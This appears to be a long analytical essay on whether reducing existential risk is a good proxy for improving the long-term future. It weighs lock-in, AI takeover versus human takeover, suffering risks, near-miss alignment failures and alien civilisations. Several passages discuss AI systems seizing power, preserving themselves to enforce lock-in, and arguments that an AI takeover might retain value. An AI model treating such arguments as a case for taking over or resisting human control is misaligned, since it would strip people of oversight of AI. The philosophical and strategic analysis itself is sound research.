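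The best uses of resources should be compared with likely uses, not with all possible ones. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but that doesn't make a worthless future likely, just as people build working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is one. A heavy-tailed distribution of efficiency, in which extreme values are fairly common, isn't enough to show that likely uses are nearly worthless compared with the best. The best uses could be ten times or a thousand times as efficient as likely ones, depending on how heavy the tail is and where physics cuts it off.

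The evidence is limited and comes mostly from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. A factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand, although some reported much larger ratios.

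Psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, provides some evidence against heavy tails. Perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus (the Weber–Fechner law), so each doubling adds about the same amount of sensation. Pleasant feelings may behave similarly. But even if this is true within each kind of experience, the differences between kinds could still be huge. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding one baby may still be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

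Intuitions about gambles also count somewhat against the claim. Most people would probably prefer a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best experience possible for any being, and otherwise ten years that are neutral on balance. This suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. But they may be unable to imagine it. Evolution would have favoured making extreme pain easier to produce than extreme joy, since an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Other kinds of minds might not have this limitation. On theories that value satisfied preferences or the appreciation of beauty, it isn't clear how to measure such a gap. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right.

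Even if the claim is true, it supports the proxy only under an unusual definition of catastrophe. Nearly every future without large amounts of valorium, including the common-sense utopia, would belong to the low cluster and so count as a catastrophe. Preventing extinction would then be only a small part of reducing existential risk, and a strategy would reduce that risk mainly by making it more likely that somebody produces valorium. If value instead has a low ceiling, reducing existential risk would mostly mean preventing extinction. Someone who gives each view a 30 per cent chance, and so thinks Dichotomy is 60 per cent likely, can't use that figure to defend one ranking of strategies, because the risks she should reduce depend on which view is true.

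### When different groups control different parts of the future

Both convergence and valorium seem to imply two clusters only if the whole future turns out the same way. Yet groups with different values might divide up space, roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. If one group produces valorium and the others produce things of negligible value, the future's value will be proportional to the share of space the valorium producers control, which could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi add that each person may also divide their resources between selfish uses, good moral causes and mistaken ones.

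Small changes in these shares can matter a lot. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and that, if it does, groups with the right values will control 30 per cent of resources. Expected value is then 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24, where 1 is the best possible future. Raising the share to 31 per cent adds 0.008. A strategy that changed only the chance of survival would have to cut existential risk from 20 to about 17.3 per cent to do as much good. But nobody would call losing one per cent of the universe's resources an existential catastrophe, so work on raising the share would not count as reducing existential risk.

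Division weakens Dichotomy less in some circumstances. If value has a low ceiling, a modest share of the resources might be enough to approach it, as long as the other groups don't create anything terrible. If thousands of groups made independent choices, the good and bad choices would tend to average out, and all surviving futures might be worth about the same. But anything that influences all the groups early on, such as the values of the AI systems they use, could still shift the average.

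Trade could also reduce the number of intermediate futures, because groups that want different things can often each get most of what they want. *Beyond Maxipok* gives this as a reason for assigning intermediate futures a low probability, and then sets them aside. MacAskill and Assadi's objection depends on these futures, so much of the dispute is about how likely the universe is to stay divided, which neither side estimates.

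### When a planner is unsure whether Dichotomy is true

Nobody can be certain about convergence, ceilings on value or valorium. If a planner gives some probability to a distribution with two sharp peaks and some to a smooth one, her overall distribution is a weighted average of the two, with plenty of probability in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi offer this as an argument against Dichotomy but warn that it is "too quick". If the best futures would be far better if Dichotomy is true than if it is false, the possibility that it is true could dominate the calculation even at a modest probability.

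In the previous section, Option A gained 0.5 by making survival more likely, and Option B gained 4 by making surviving futures better. If Dichotomy is true, B gains nothing. Someone who thinks Dichotomy is 80 per cent likely should still choose B, because its expected gain is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The two options are equal when the probability is 87.5 per cent. But if A's gain is ten times larger when Dichotomy is true, A is better once Dichotomy is more than about 41 per cent likely.

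This raises the question of whether more is at stake under Dichotomy. One might argue that more is at stake if societies converge, because they will converge only if there are objective moral truths, and less is at stake if there are none. MacAskill and Assadi reply that societies could fail to converge even if such truths exist, since people could avoid learning them or not care about them.

For the other two defences, the answer depends on how one compares amounts of value between moral theories that disagree about what value is. One could assume that all theories agree on the size of the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, or between the best outcome and one worth zero. Or one could assume that they agree on how widely value varies across outcomes, or on some small familiar difference, such as how bad it is to stub a toe. A reasonable ceiling doesn't make the best futures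 better than they would be without one under any of the methods considered. But if theories agree on how widely value varies or on how bad it is to stub a toe, the best futures are better with valorium than without it.

However, the same reasoning favours ever more extreme theories. A view on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest outweighs one on which it is ten times better. A view with a ratio of a hundred thousand then outweighs that, unless the planner is at least a hundred times less confident in it, and the same argument applies to a view with a ratio of ten billion. The expected value of the best future may not even be finite. This is a good reason to distrust these methods of comparison, but philosophers have not agreed on a better one. Uncertainty about Dichotomy still weakens the case for the proxy, but nobody can currently calculate by how much.

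### Whether anything short of catastrophe has lasting effects

Maxipok could also be right for a reason unrelated to clusters. Perhaps the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in moral values all fade over thousands of years, and only a catastrophe such as extinction has lasting effects. *Beyond Maxipok* presents this as the basis of the principle. People usually can't predict what their actions will do beyond a "foresight horizon", which may be a thousand years away or much less. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent. If all other effects fade, the best a planner can do is make sure that humanity reaches the horizon without such a catastrophe.

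This argument supports a narrower rule than Maxipok. If even global dictatorships eventually disappear, only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, and the rule should be to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this rule wouldn't favour work on AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, since AI systems that replaced humanity could carry on its civilisation. Someone who wants to prevent AI takeover for the sake of the far future must therefore believe that the values of whoever controls a civilisation can have very long-lasting effects. It would be odd to believe this of an AI system's values but not of a human government's.

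The main positive reason to expect lock-in is AI. Human regimes change partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. An AI system enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with an earlier version to check that its goals haven't changed. It could also stop anybody from amending the constitution. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that such a system could preserve itself indefinitely, and MacAskill and Assadi rely on their argument.

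Space settlement might have a similar effect. Attackers would have to cross light-years and hit precise targets, while defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If defence is this much easier than attack, the first group to settle each star system might control it forever and preserve its own values there.

Ordinary political events could have permanent consequences if they happen shortly before such a lock-in. A dictator whose power is secure for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and advanced AI might arrive within those twenty. MacAskill and Assadi judge that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

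That is a judgement, not a calculation, and no known institution has lasted even a small fraction of the time in question. An enforcer with fixed goals would still have to apply them to new circumstances, and new evidence could change how it interprets them. Still, ruling out persistence would require confidence that all these mechanisms will fail, and there seems to be little basis for that.

Even if lock-in is likely, a planner's action has to change what gets locked in, and in a direction she can predict. The proposals in *Beyond Existential Risk* include treaties that expire unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and arrangements that prevent any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI. *Beyond Maxipok* is more sceptical about attempts to choose a permanent outcome, because most stable states other than good reflective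 governance would prevent later generations from correcting mistakes. Both sources can support measures that keep decisions open, and planners can justify those measures without knowing which final outcome is best.

### Counting bad lock-ins as catastrophes

If lock-in is the main way to affect the value of surviving futures, a defender of the proxy can reply that bad lock-ins are already existential catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt makes this reply in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper. He finds MacAskill and Assadi's Dichotomy relatively implausible and doubts that Bostrom would have accepted it. He is more sympathetic to a weaker version, on which most lock-ins that predictably lead away from the best outcomes make the future less than 10 per cent as good as it would otherwise have been, and so count as catastrophes themselves. He accepts exceptions, such as an even division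 of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't, but thinks the claim could still be true often enough to guide many decisions.

This definition wasn't invented to save the theory. Bostrom had already made much the same reply to the objection in Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). The possible sources of existential risk listed on his website *Existential Risk* also include dystopian forms of evolution, races to colonise space, and practices that make permanent global totalitarianism more likely.

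An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the redefinition. Suppose that, if nobody acts, there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a 40 per cent chance of a permanent dictatorship worth 8, and a 50 per cent chance of an open future worth 100. One strategy halves the risk of extinction and keeps the ratio of dictatorship to open futures the same. A second strategy doesn't change the risk of extinction but shifts 5 percentage points of probability from dictatorship to an open future.

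| Strategy | Cut in risk if only extinction counts | Cut in risk if dictatorship also counts | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the risk of extinction | 5 points | 2.8 points | 3.0 |
| Prevent some dictatorships | 0 points | 5 points | 4.6 |

The proxy ranks the strategies correctly only if it counts dictatorship as well as extinction. The redefinition works because a future worth 8 is close enough to worthless for the planner to treat it like extinction. Now suppose the dictatorship is worth 40. Halving the risk of extinction gains 3.7, and preventing dictatorships gains 3.0. Under Cotton-Barratt's cut-off, the dictatorship no longer counts as a catastrophe, so the proxy correctly ranks halving extinction risk first, but it gives a score of zero to a strategy that does about four fifths as much good. If that strategy reduced the probability of dictatorship by 7 percentage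 points instead of 5, it would gain 4.2 and be the better choice, but its score would still be zero.

So the reply successfully defends the proxy when nearly all the lock-ins at issue are either close to worthless or close to harmless. MacAskill and Assadi's objection still holds for losses in between, and for small losses that are larger than the available cut in risk, like the 5 per cent loss in the Strong World Government case. They propose replacing existential risk with a much wider category of "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent.

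Where this defence of the proxy works, it does so by counting dictatorships as existential catastrophes instead of surviving futures. That reclassifies trajectory impact as existential impact without changing what any strategy achieves. The new label can still be useful, because a planner who adopts it will include dictatorships in her estimate of the risk. But it doesn't support the common practice of ranking AI strategies by the probability of extinction or AI takeover alone. To use the broader measure, she has to judge how much value each kind of lock-in would leave.

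The official choosing between a permanent authority and shared control has to make that judgement. If the authority would probably leave less than a tenth of the value that shared control would make possible, setting it up is itself an existential catastrophe, and ranking by existential risk favours shared control. If it would leave 60 per cent, setting it up isn't an existential catastrophe by Cotton-Barratt's cut-off, and the same ranking favours the authority. But if existential risk starts at 20 per cent, a 40 per cent loss of value outweighs even removing that risk completely.

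## Valuing the futures in which AI takes over

Counting bad lock-ins as catastrophes means the proxy treats more kinds of future as equally worthless. A lifeless Earth and a galaxy run by AI systems both count as catastrophes, so preventing either counts the same. D, the value given catastrophe, includes both, so it can change when a strategy prevents one kind of catastrophe but not another. Strategies often do this, since work on pandemics mostly prevents extinction and work on AI alignment mostly prevents takeover.

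### How much the value of a takeover can matter

Suppose the probability of survival is 80 per cent, of extinction 10 per cent and of AI takeover 10 per cent. One strategy moves 5 percentage points of probability from extinction to survival, and another moves 5 points from takeover to survival. Both cut existential risk from 20 to 15 per cent. Extinction has value 0, takeover has value T, and survival has value K, which is either 1 or 0.1. The first strategy therefore gains 0.05 × K in expected value, and the second gains 0.05 × (K − T).

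| Value of a takeover (T) | Prevent extinction, K = 1 | Prevent takeover, K = 1 | Prevent extinction, K = 0.1 | Prevent takeover, K = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| +0.02 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| −0.02 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

If K is 1, the proxy is off by only 2 per cent, which hardly matters when every other number is a guess. If K is 0.1, it is off by 20 per cent. The error depends on the size of T relative to K, so people who expect little value from human survival have the most reason to care what a takeover would be worth.

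The proxy does worse with a strategy that shifts 5 percentage points of probability from extinction to takeover. Existential risk stays at 20 per cent, so the strategy scores zero on the proxy, but it changes expected value by 0.05 × T, a gain or loss of 0.001 depending on the sign of T.

A takeover worth 0.02 might not count as an existential catastrophe. It lies outside the band of 0.001 around zero that Forethought uses. On Greaves's definition, the answer depends on the threshold. If K is 0.1, such a takeover destroys about three quarters as much expected value as extinction, so it counts as an existential catastrophe if her threshold is 50 per cent but not if it is 90 per cent.

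The figure of 0.02 is only an illustration. There are serious arguments for valuing a takeover anywhere from far below zero to above human survival.

### Whether an AI civilisation could be worth something

An AI takeover might be what an essay quoted earlier called a "catastrophe of replacement", with a civilisation of machines carrying on after humanity. Anyone who values wellbeing impartially can't dismiss that civilisation merely because its members want different things from humans. If the machines are conscious, or if satisfying a preference is good whoever holds it, their lives count, even if their goals aren't admirable. A person's pleasure in owning an expensive watch counts even though the watch itself has no moral importance, and an AI's pleasure in making paperclips would count in the same way.

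There is some reason to think that AI systems that took over would be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, but their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 500 million years ago, so consciousness has probably evolved more than once. Some leading theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, not by what it is made of. An AI that learnt from human writing would also pick up human concepts of what is valuable, even if it didn't end up with human preferences.

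The argument also lowers K. Few people are trying to fill the universe with happy beings. Most of them want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families, many want to preserve wild habitats regardless of how the animals there fare, and they breed animals in order to eat them. Aligned AI would serve these preferences. A few billion very rich people might therefore produce less wellbeing than a much larger population of conscious AI systems, in which case T would be at least as large as K and alignment work would do nothing for the long-term future. (It could still save the lives of everyone now alive.)

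One reply is that value produced on purpose should far exceed value produced as a side effect. Suppose someone devotes a thousandth of all resources to creating the best possible lives, which yields a million times more value per unit than ordinary economic activity. That thousandth then produces about a thousand times as much value as everything else combined. The question becomes whether humans or AI systems are more likely to set such a share aside.

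In a toy model, a planner would prefer human control to AI takeover. Suppose there are a million possible moral outlooks, and humanity holds a thousand of them in equal shares, including the planner's own. If humans keep control, her outlook directs a thousandth of all resources. If an AI takes over and its outlooks are drawn at random from the million, her outlook directs a millionth in expectation. This holds however many outlooks the AI has, because a larger set is more likely to include hers but gives it a smaller share. Human control is therefore a thousand times better by her standards.

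But a random draw is a poor model of an AI that learnt from human data. If such an AI put half its weight on humanity's thousand outlooks, hers would get about a two-thousandth, and human control would be only twice as good for her. Human values will also be partly redrawn in later generations. Hardly anyone held utilitarian views 500 years ago, so a utilitarian can't assume that many people will hold them 500 years from now. Still, future people will share more with her than an AI does, including their biology and much of their situation. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how much of human morality an AI would retain if its training went wrong badly enough for it to seize power.

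Human control also keeps more options open. If people stay in charge, they could later decide that AI systems deserve the universe and hand it over, but humans couldn't undo a takeover. Keeping this option is valuable only if the people in charge would think carefully about the question and act on the answer.

All this gives good reason to doubt that a takeover would be worth exactly zero, but much weaker reason to think it would be worth as much as survival. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI civilisation would be half as good as a human one, and otherwise expects it to have no value. She should put T at 5 per cent of K. Preventing a takeover is then worth 5 per cent less to her than preventing extinction, a difference that is unlikely to change a ranking.

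### When people take over instead

Alignment work makes AI systems do what their operators want, and some operators may want to seize power. A planner who counts AI takeover as a catastrophe, but not takeover by a small group of people, would give full credit to a strategy that only replaced the first with the second. Suppose a strategy lowers the probability of AI takeover by 5 percentage points, but raises the probability of human takeover by 3, so that the probability of survival without takeover rises by only 2. She would give the strategy a score of 5, but if both kinds of takeover are worthless, it does only as much good as one that turns 2 points of AI takeover into survival without takeover.

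Davidson (2025) leans towards the view in his title, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, though he presents the piece as a rough research note. He first compares the average AI system with the average person. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life sometimes still does. Developers try to reward only good behaviour in AI systems, and can monitor a system in training far more closely than any society can monitor a person. He found the AI systems of the time kinder and more honest than most people.

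But a person or AI that takes over the world is probably worse than average, and correcting for this could lower the estimate for AI more than the estimate for humans, because AI values are harder to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human values score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10, AI values score 60 with a standard deviation of 30, both follow a bell curve, and anyone or anything that scores below 30 seizes power. The humans who seize power then average about 26 and the AI systems about 14, even though AI scores higher on average.

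Davidson thinks this picture overstates the problem, because whether an agent seizes power depends less on its ultimate goals than on its willingness to cooperate and respect the law. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent goals. He expects human power grabs to select strongly for bad character, since the people most likely to grab absolute power tend to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. They may also be sadistic or want revenge, unlike an AI whose goals are merely strange. However, a ruler who already has everything has less reason to mistreat anyone.

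The weakest part of the case is its reliance on the pleasant manner of chatbots, as Davidson partly recognises. He expects developers to train future systems largely on tasks that a computer scores automatically, such as writing software. This would instil drives like finishing on time and avoiding anything unnecessary for the task, and an AI that ran the universe on such drives might waste most of it. If alignment is hard, takeover would also be more likely and the AI that takes over would have worse values, so the likelihood of takeover and the AI's values can't be judged separately. In the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one participant recalls that earlier discussions had instead concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

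Nobody has observed an AI takeover or a human takeover using AI, and it would be rash to build a strategy on one being better than the other. But Davidson's argument does show that a planner shouldn't count a human takeover as survival just because humans are in charge. If she does, she will give no credit to measures that prevent AI-enabled coups.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

A takeover could also be worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. They argue that these are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* requires the suffering to be large relative to everything that might happen in the future, not just by today's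 standards.

An s-risk can arise without anyone wanting suffering. A superintelligent AI that is indifferent to suffering might build huge numbers of worker systems that can feel pain, if pain turned out to be an efficient way to make them learn. It might also run detailed simulations of evolution for research, with suffering animals inside them. If several powerful AI systems competed, one might threaten to create suffering to extort resources from another that cared about preventing it.

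S-risks aren't the same as existential catastrophes. If 99 per cent of an enormous population lived wonderfully and 1 per cent lived in misery, there would be suffering on an astronomical scale. This future would still count as survival under the proxy, and most people who weigh happiness and suffering equally would call it a triumph.

Whether such a future is better than extinction depends on how much weight one gives to suffering. Suppose that a surviving future contains 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, that a takeover contains no happiness and 5 units of suffering, and that extinction leaves neither. If a unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness, then

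Value of survival = 100 − w

Value of a takeover = −5w

Turning extinction into survival gains 100 − w, which is negative when w is above 100, while turning a takeover into survival gains 100 + 4w, which is positive for any w. If w is 1, preventing a takeover is only slightly better than preventing extinction, gaining 104 rather than 99. If w is 200, preventing a takeover gains 900 and preventing extinction loses 100.

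On the downside-focused view, the main aim should be to prevent very bad futures. Some of its supporters think suffering matters more than happiness, and others see little value in creating new happy people. Preventing extinction makes it more likely that some civilisation settles space, which makes suffering on a vast scale possible. A misaligned superintelligence would probably settle space anyway, so preventing a takeover doesn't add that risk in the same way. It replaces an expansion by an AI indifferent to suffering with one whose leaders have at least some concern for it.

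Downside-focused people don't generally conclude that anyone should try to cause extinction. Most other people have strong reasons to want humanity to continue, and it is better to reduce suffering in cooperation with them than to work against them. Downside-focused people are also often unsure that their view is right. They do rank priorities differently, with AI safety near the top and other work to prevent extinction much lower.

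The case for alignment work depends on the assumption that a takeover involves more suffering than survival. If the takeover in the example contained only half a unit of suffering, preventing it would gain 100 − 0.5w, and anyone with w above 200 would oppose preventing it as well. One reason to worry about survival, given in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, is that AI aligned with present values might lock in society's moral blind spots. A human-run future that kept factory farming and extended the same indifference to digital minds could contain a lot of suffering.

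People who weigh happiness and suffering about equally have a fairly good reason to expect positive value overall. Many agents will try to create wonderful futures and hardly any will try to create terrible ones, so the worst outcomes require things to go wrong in rather specific ways. But even a small probability of a bad enough outcome can make T negative.

### When alignment nearly succeeds

If a takeover's value could be far below zero, a planner also needs to know which misaligned systems would be worst. These may be the ones whose goals are closest to human values. An AI trained to care about happiness has a particular interest in minds, unlike one that cares only about paperclips, so a mistake in its goals could produce minds that suffer. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, calls such an outcome a near miss.

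In his starkest example, SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description V of human values, but an error makes it maximise −V. It then creates the worst future it can, and the more accurate the description, the worse the result. He doesn't think this exact failure is likely, since developers can check for it. But people make mistakes of this kind, as when a staff member on Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign wrote that a fraudulent email was "legitimate" when he meant the opposite. In a milder example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but it slightly misunderstands happiness and builds minds with severe mental illnesses. Each region of space would contain far less suffering than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering.

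Tomasik illustrates the danger of a flipped sign with a calculation. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. Making an AI care about reducing suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, but an AI with the sign of its goal flipped would create nearly the full amount. If the chance of a flip is above one in a million, instilling the concern does more harm than good in expectation. This danger is much smaller for an AI that aims only at something rare and good, since flipping its goal would remove only the little that would have existed anyway.

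The risk of a near miss therefore rises and then falls as alignment research progresses. With no research, AI doesn't aim at human values at all, so it can't narrowly miss them, and with perfect research it hits them. The risk peaks somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether the field is now before or after that peak.

There is a plausible argument that alignment is already past the point of greatest risk. Every developer wants its systems to do roughly what it intends, whether or not it cares about catastrophic risk, and the obvious methods can probably get them close to that. If so, an AI with entirely random goals was never likely, and better alignment mostly moves systems from nearly right to right. The argument assumes that the risk falls steadily as alignment improves from there, but an AI that cared more about sentient life would also create more of it, with more opportunities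 for error.

Tomasik isn't sure that near misses are worse overall than the alternatives. A slightly misaligned AI might understand enough to avoid the worst kinds of agony, which a paperclip maximiser would have no objection to simulating, or it might misunderstand sentience so badly that it created very few sentient beings. He thinks people who worry about near misses can do more good by working on how to avoid them than by trying to speed up or slow down alignment research as a whole. That seems right, because systems that accept correction give their developers time to notice a flawed goal, and systems with limited tasks don't need a full description of human values, so an error can't invert one. A planner who looks only at the probability of takeover can't distinguish this work from work that reduces that probability equally but makes the remaining failures worse.

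### Whether other civilisations would take humanity's place

Extinction has so far been valued at zero, on the assumption that nobody else would use the resources humanity would have used. But other civilisations may eventually reach the same galaxies. In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Maxime Riché estimates that they would recover 84 per cent of what humanity's descendants would have had, based on Cook's (2022) model of how common space-faring civilisations are. His conservative estimate, based on Finnveden's (2019) model, is 64 per cent.

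Both figures rest on a disputed assumption about how to make decisions. Under causal decision theory, people should count only the effects of their actions, while under evidential decision theory they should also count what their actions are evidence for. A large enough universe may contain exact copies of present-day humanity, too far away for anyone here to affect, who face the same choices and decide the same way. On the evidential view, people here should consider what their choices imply about the choices of all those copies.

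To see why this matters, suppose two descriptions of the universe are equally likely. In the empty one, there is a single humanity, which would settle 100 units of space that nobody else would ever reach. In the crowded one, there are 50 copies of humanity, each of which would get only 10 units because of competition from its neighbours. If any of the copies died out, its neighbours would take 95 per cent of its share. A person who counts only her own humanity weights the two descriptions by 100 and 10, so the expected recovery is 9.5 ÷ 110, or about 9 per cent. A person who counts every copy weights them by 100 and 500, and the expected recovery is 475 ÷ 600, or 79 per cent. The astronomy is the same in both calculations. (These numbers are invented and much simpler than Riché's models.)

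Riché accepts that, on a purely causal view, the claim that others would take most of the resources is mostly incorrect. He suggests that someone unsure between the two theories should still act largely on the evidential one, because the number of copies may be so large that it dominates the calculation. He admits that this isn't fully rigorous. It resembles the argument that the moral theory with the largest stakes should take precedence, and is open to the same doubts.

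Two other considerations affect the recovery rate regardless of decision theory. Earth should remain habitable for another one or two billion years, so another intelligent species might evolve here and settle space instead, which would raise the rate even if humanity has no neighbours. But some resources may decay before anyone else arrives, which would lower it.

The resources also have to go to civilisations that would use them well. Riché's introduction to the same series, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, treats this as a separate hypothesis, that humanity's civilisation would produce about as much value as the others. Nobody has evidence about alien values, so humanity may have no good reason to think itself better than average. But if people can still improve humanity's future, extinction would remove a chance to do better than average.

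If both hypotheses hold, the strategies at the start of this section are no longer close in value. If K is 1 and other civilisations would use the resources as well as humans would, extinction is worth 0.84, and moving 5 percentage points from extinction to survival gains 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008. A misaligned AI that spread through space would take the resources and keep other civilisations out. If it did nothing valuable with them, moving 5 points from takeover to survival would gain 0.05, more than six times as much. Even removing the entire 10 per cent risk of extinction would gain only 0.016. On the conservative figure of 64 per cent, preventing 5 points of extinction gains 0.018, still little more than a third of the gain from preventing 5 points of takeover.

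The takeover is so harmful here because the AI expands, so an AI that killed everyone and then broke down would count as extinction, with a value of 0.84. Riché therefore suggests shifting away from reducing extinction risk and towards raising the probability that humanity's civilisation is aligned, given that it spreads into space. A strategy that helped humanity survive long enough to build a misaligned, expanding AI would be harmful. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from extinction to such a takeover would lower expected value by 0.042 without changing existential risk.

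## Asking which worlds a strategy saves and how long they last

Any estimate of existential risk is an average over worlds that a planner can't yet tell apart. If she puts the risk at 20 per cent, she may think it is 5 per cent if AI developers are careful and 35 per cent if they are reckless. Two strategies that lower her estimate by the same amount can therefore save different worlds, and survival may be worth much more, or last much longer, in some of them than in others.

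### Why equal cuts in risk can have unequal value

Let c be the amount by which a strategy cuts the risk in a particular kind of world, and let K be the value given survival in that kind of world. Assume again that a catastrophe has value zero, and that the strategy doesn't change K within any kind of world. The strategy then adds c × K in each, and its overall effect is the average of these products, weighted by how likely each kind of world is:

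Change in E[V] = E[c × K]

Statisticians define the covariance of two quantities as the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so Cov(c, K) = E[c × K] − E[c] × E[K]. Rearranging gives

Change in E[V] = E[c] × E[K] + Cov(c, K)

E[c] is the expected cut in risk, which is all that the proxy measures. The covariance is positive if the strategy cuts risk most in worlds where survival is worth most, and negative if it does so in worlds where survival is worth least. If the covariance is zero for every available strategy, the proxy ranks them correctly.

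### Peaceful and violent worlds

Philip Trammell raised this problem in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018). He argued that even if the future is very valuable on average, it may not be valuable in worlds where someone only just prevented a particular catastrophe. An effort to prevent nuclear war saves the world only if a nuclear war would otherwise have happened, and such a world is probably more prone to war than people had thought.

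His example concerns human psychology. Violence may keep declining until people live at peace forever, or some anger and impulsiveness may always remain and keep causing fights, mass torture and world wars. If the future is very good in the first case but worse than nothing in the second, the risk of a war that ends humanity means that some of the worst futures may be cut short.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the peaceful hypothesis is 60 per cent likely and makes survival worth 100, while the violent one is 40 per cent likely and makes it worth −50. The expected value of survival is then 40, so it looks well worth protecting. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either world, but war is much more likely in the violent one.

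| Strategy | Cut in risk if peaceful | Cut in risk if violent | Expected cut | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflect asteroids | 1 point | 1 point | 1.0 points | +0.40 |
| Prevent war | 0.5 points | 2 points | 1.1 points | −0.10 |

Preventing war reduces risk more than deflecting asteroids does, but it does harm. Ranking the two by risk reduction would still be wrong even if violent worlds were worth living in. If survival in a violent world were worth +10, deflecting asteroids would add 0.64 to expected value and preventing war would add 0.38.

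The example is weakest as a claim about nuclear war. One commenter on the essay points out that many catastrophes would be accidents, which are little evidence of how violent people are. Trammell concedes that preventing nuclear war might then differ little from deflecting asteroids, although any work against deliberate attacks would still favour violent worlds. Another commenter argues that human behaviour is malleable. A near nuclear war is evidence of how people behave in present circumstances, but centuries of better institutions and social science, or even changes to human biology, could make people far less violent. Trammell accepts this as a good argument against this application of his point, but not against the point itself, since a near catastrophe might also be evidence about technology. The commenter doubts that this makes much difference, because whether people use a technology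 well also depends on their psychology. Any improvement in people's behaviour would, however, have to happen before a lock-in.

A more general reply is that the long-run value of the future depends mostly on broad facts that hold in all these worlds. For instance, agents tend to seek what makes them happier, and there is little reason to think pain is easier to create than pleasure. If so, a full analysis might show that minimising existential risk is a good simplification. Trammell finds this plausible, but thinks nobody should assume the result before doing the analysis unless they are very confident or think doom is very near. Even then, he suggests, a few people could work on the question while most work on preventing catastrophe.

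Other commenters use the argument to choose better strategies. One compares it to "mission hedging", investing so that returns are highest in the worlds where money does the most good. Moral circle expansion, the effort to extend people's moral concern to more kinds of being, may have this property. Trammell notes that it would reduce existential risk only if it succeeded in changing society, so the worlds it saved would tend to be good ones. A defence against bioterrorism has the opposite property, because it prevents extinction only if somebody is willing and able to cause it. One commenter infers that methods aimed at current biological techniques may be worse than methods that work against such a person whatever technology they use.

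It is unclear how far to take this reasoning. If a planner's decision to work on existential risk is evidence that people like her are common, she would count it as a reason for optimism about the world under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory. She could also overestimate the probability of the worlds where her work matters. One commenter found the argument relevant to many decisions but wasn't sure that it had ever led to a useful conclusion.

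### A well-run world and a badly run one

In the Forethought paper on Surviving and Flourishing, MacAskill and Trammell apply the argument to governance. Catastrophe is most likely in badly run worlds, and those worlds probably won't go on to flourish. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the future is worth 19 per cent of the best feasible future and the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent. If it is badly run, the future is worth 1 per cent and the risk is 38 per cent. On average, the value is 10 per cent and the risk is 20 per cent.

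Now suppose somebody learns that a catastrophe would have happened without her intervention. The probability that she lives in the badly run state rises from 50 per cent to

(0.5 × 0.38) ÷ (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 95%

The expected value of the future therefore falls from 10 per cent to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9 per cent. This matters even if a planner never learns that she averted a catastrophe, because she knows in advance that her work will make a difference only if one would otherwise happen. If her work removes the same fraction of the risk in both states, each percentage point of expected risk removed is worth about a fifth of what the 10 per cent average suggests.

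Strategies that remove different amounts of risk in the two states can differ even more. The descriptions in this table are only illustrations.

| Strategy | Cut if well run | Cut if badly run | Expected cut | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency controls on reckless developers | 0 points | 4 points | 2 points | 0.0002 |
| Safeguards that work under any government | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points | 0.0020 |
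| Safeguards that only careful governments adopt | 2 points | 0 points | 1 point | 0.0019 |

The emergency controls and the universal safeguards cut expected risk by the same 2 points, but the universal safeguards gain ten times as much value. The safeguards that need a careful government cut expected risk by half as much as the emergency controls but gain more than nine times as much value, so ranking these two by risk reduction puts them in the wrong order.

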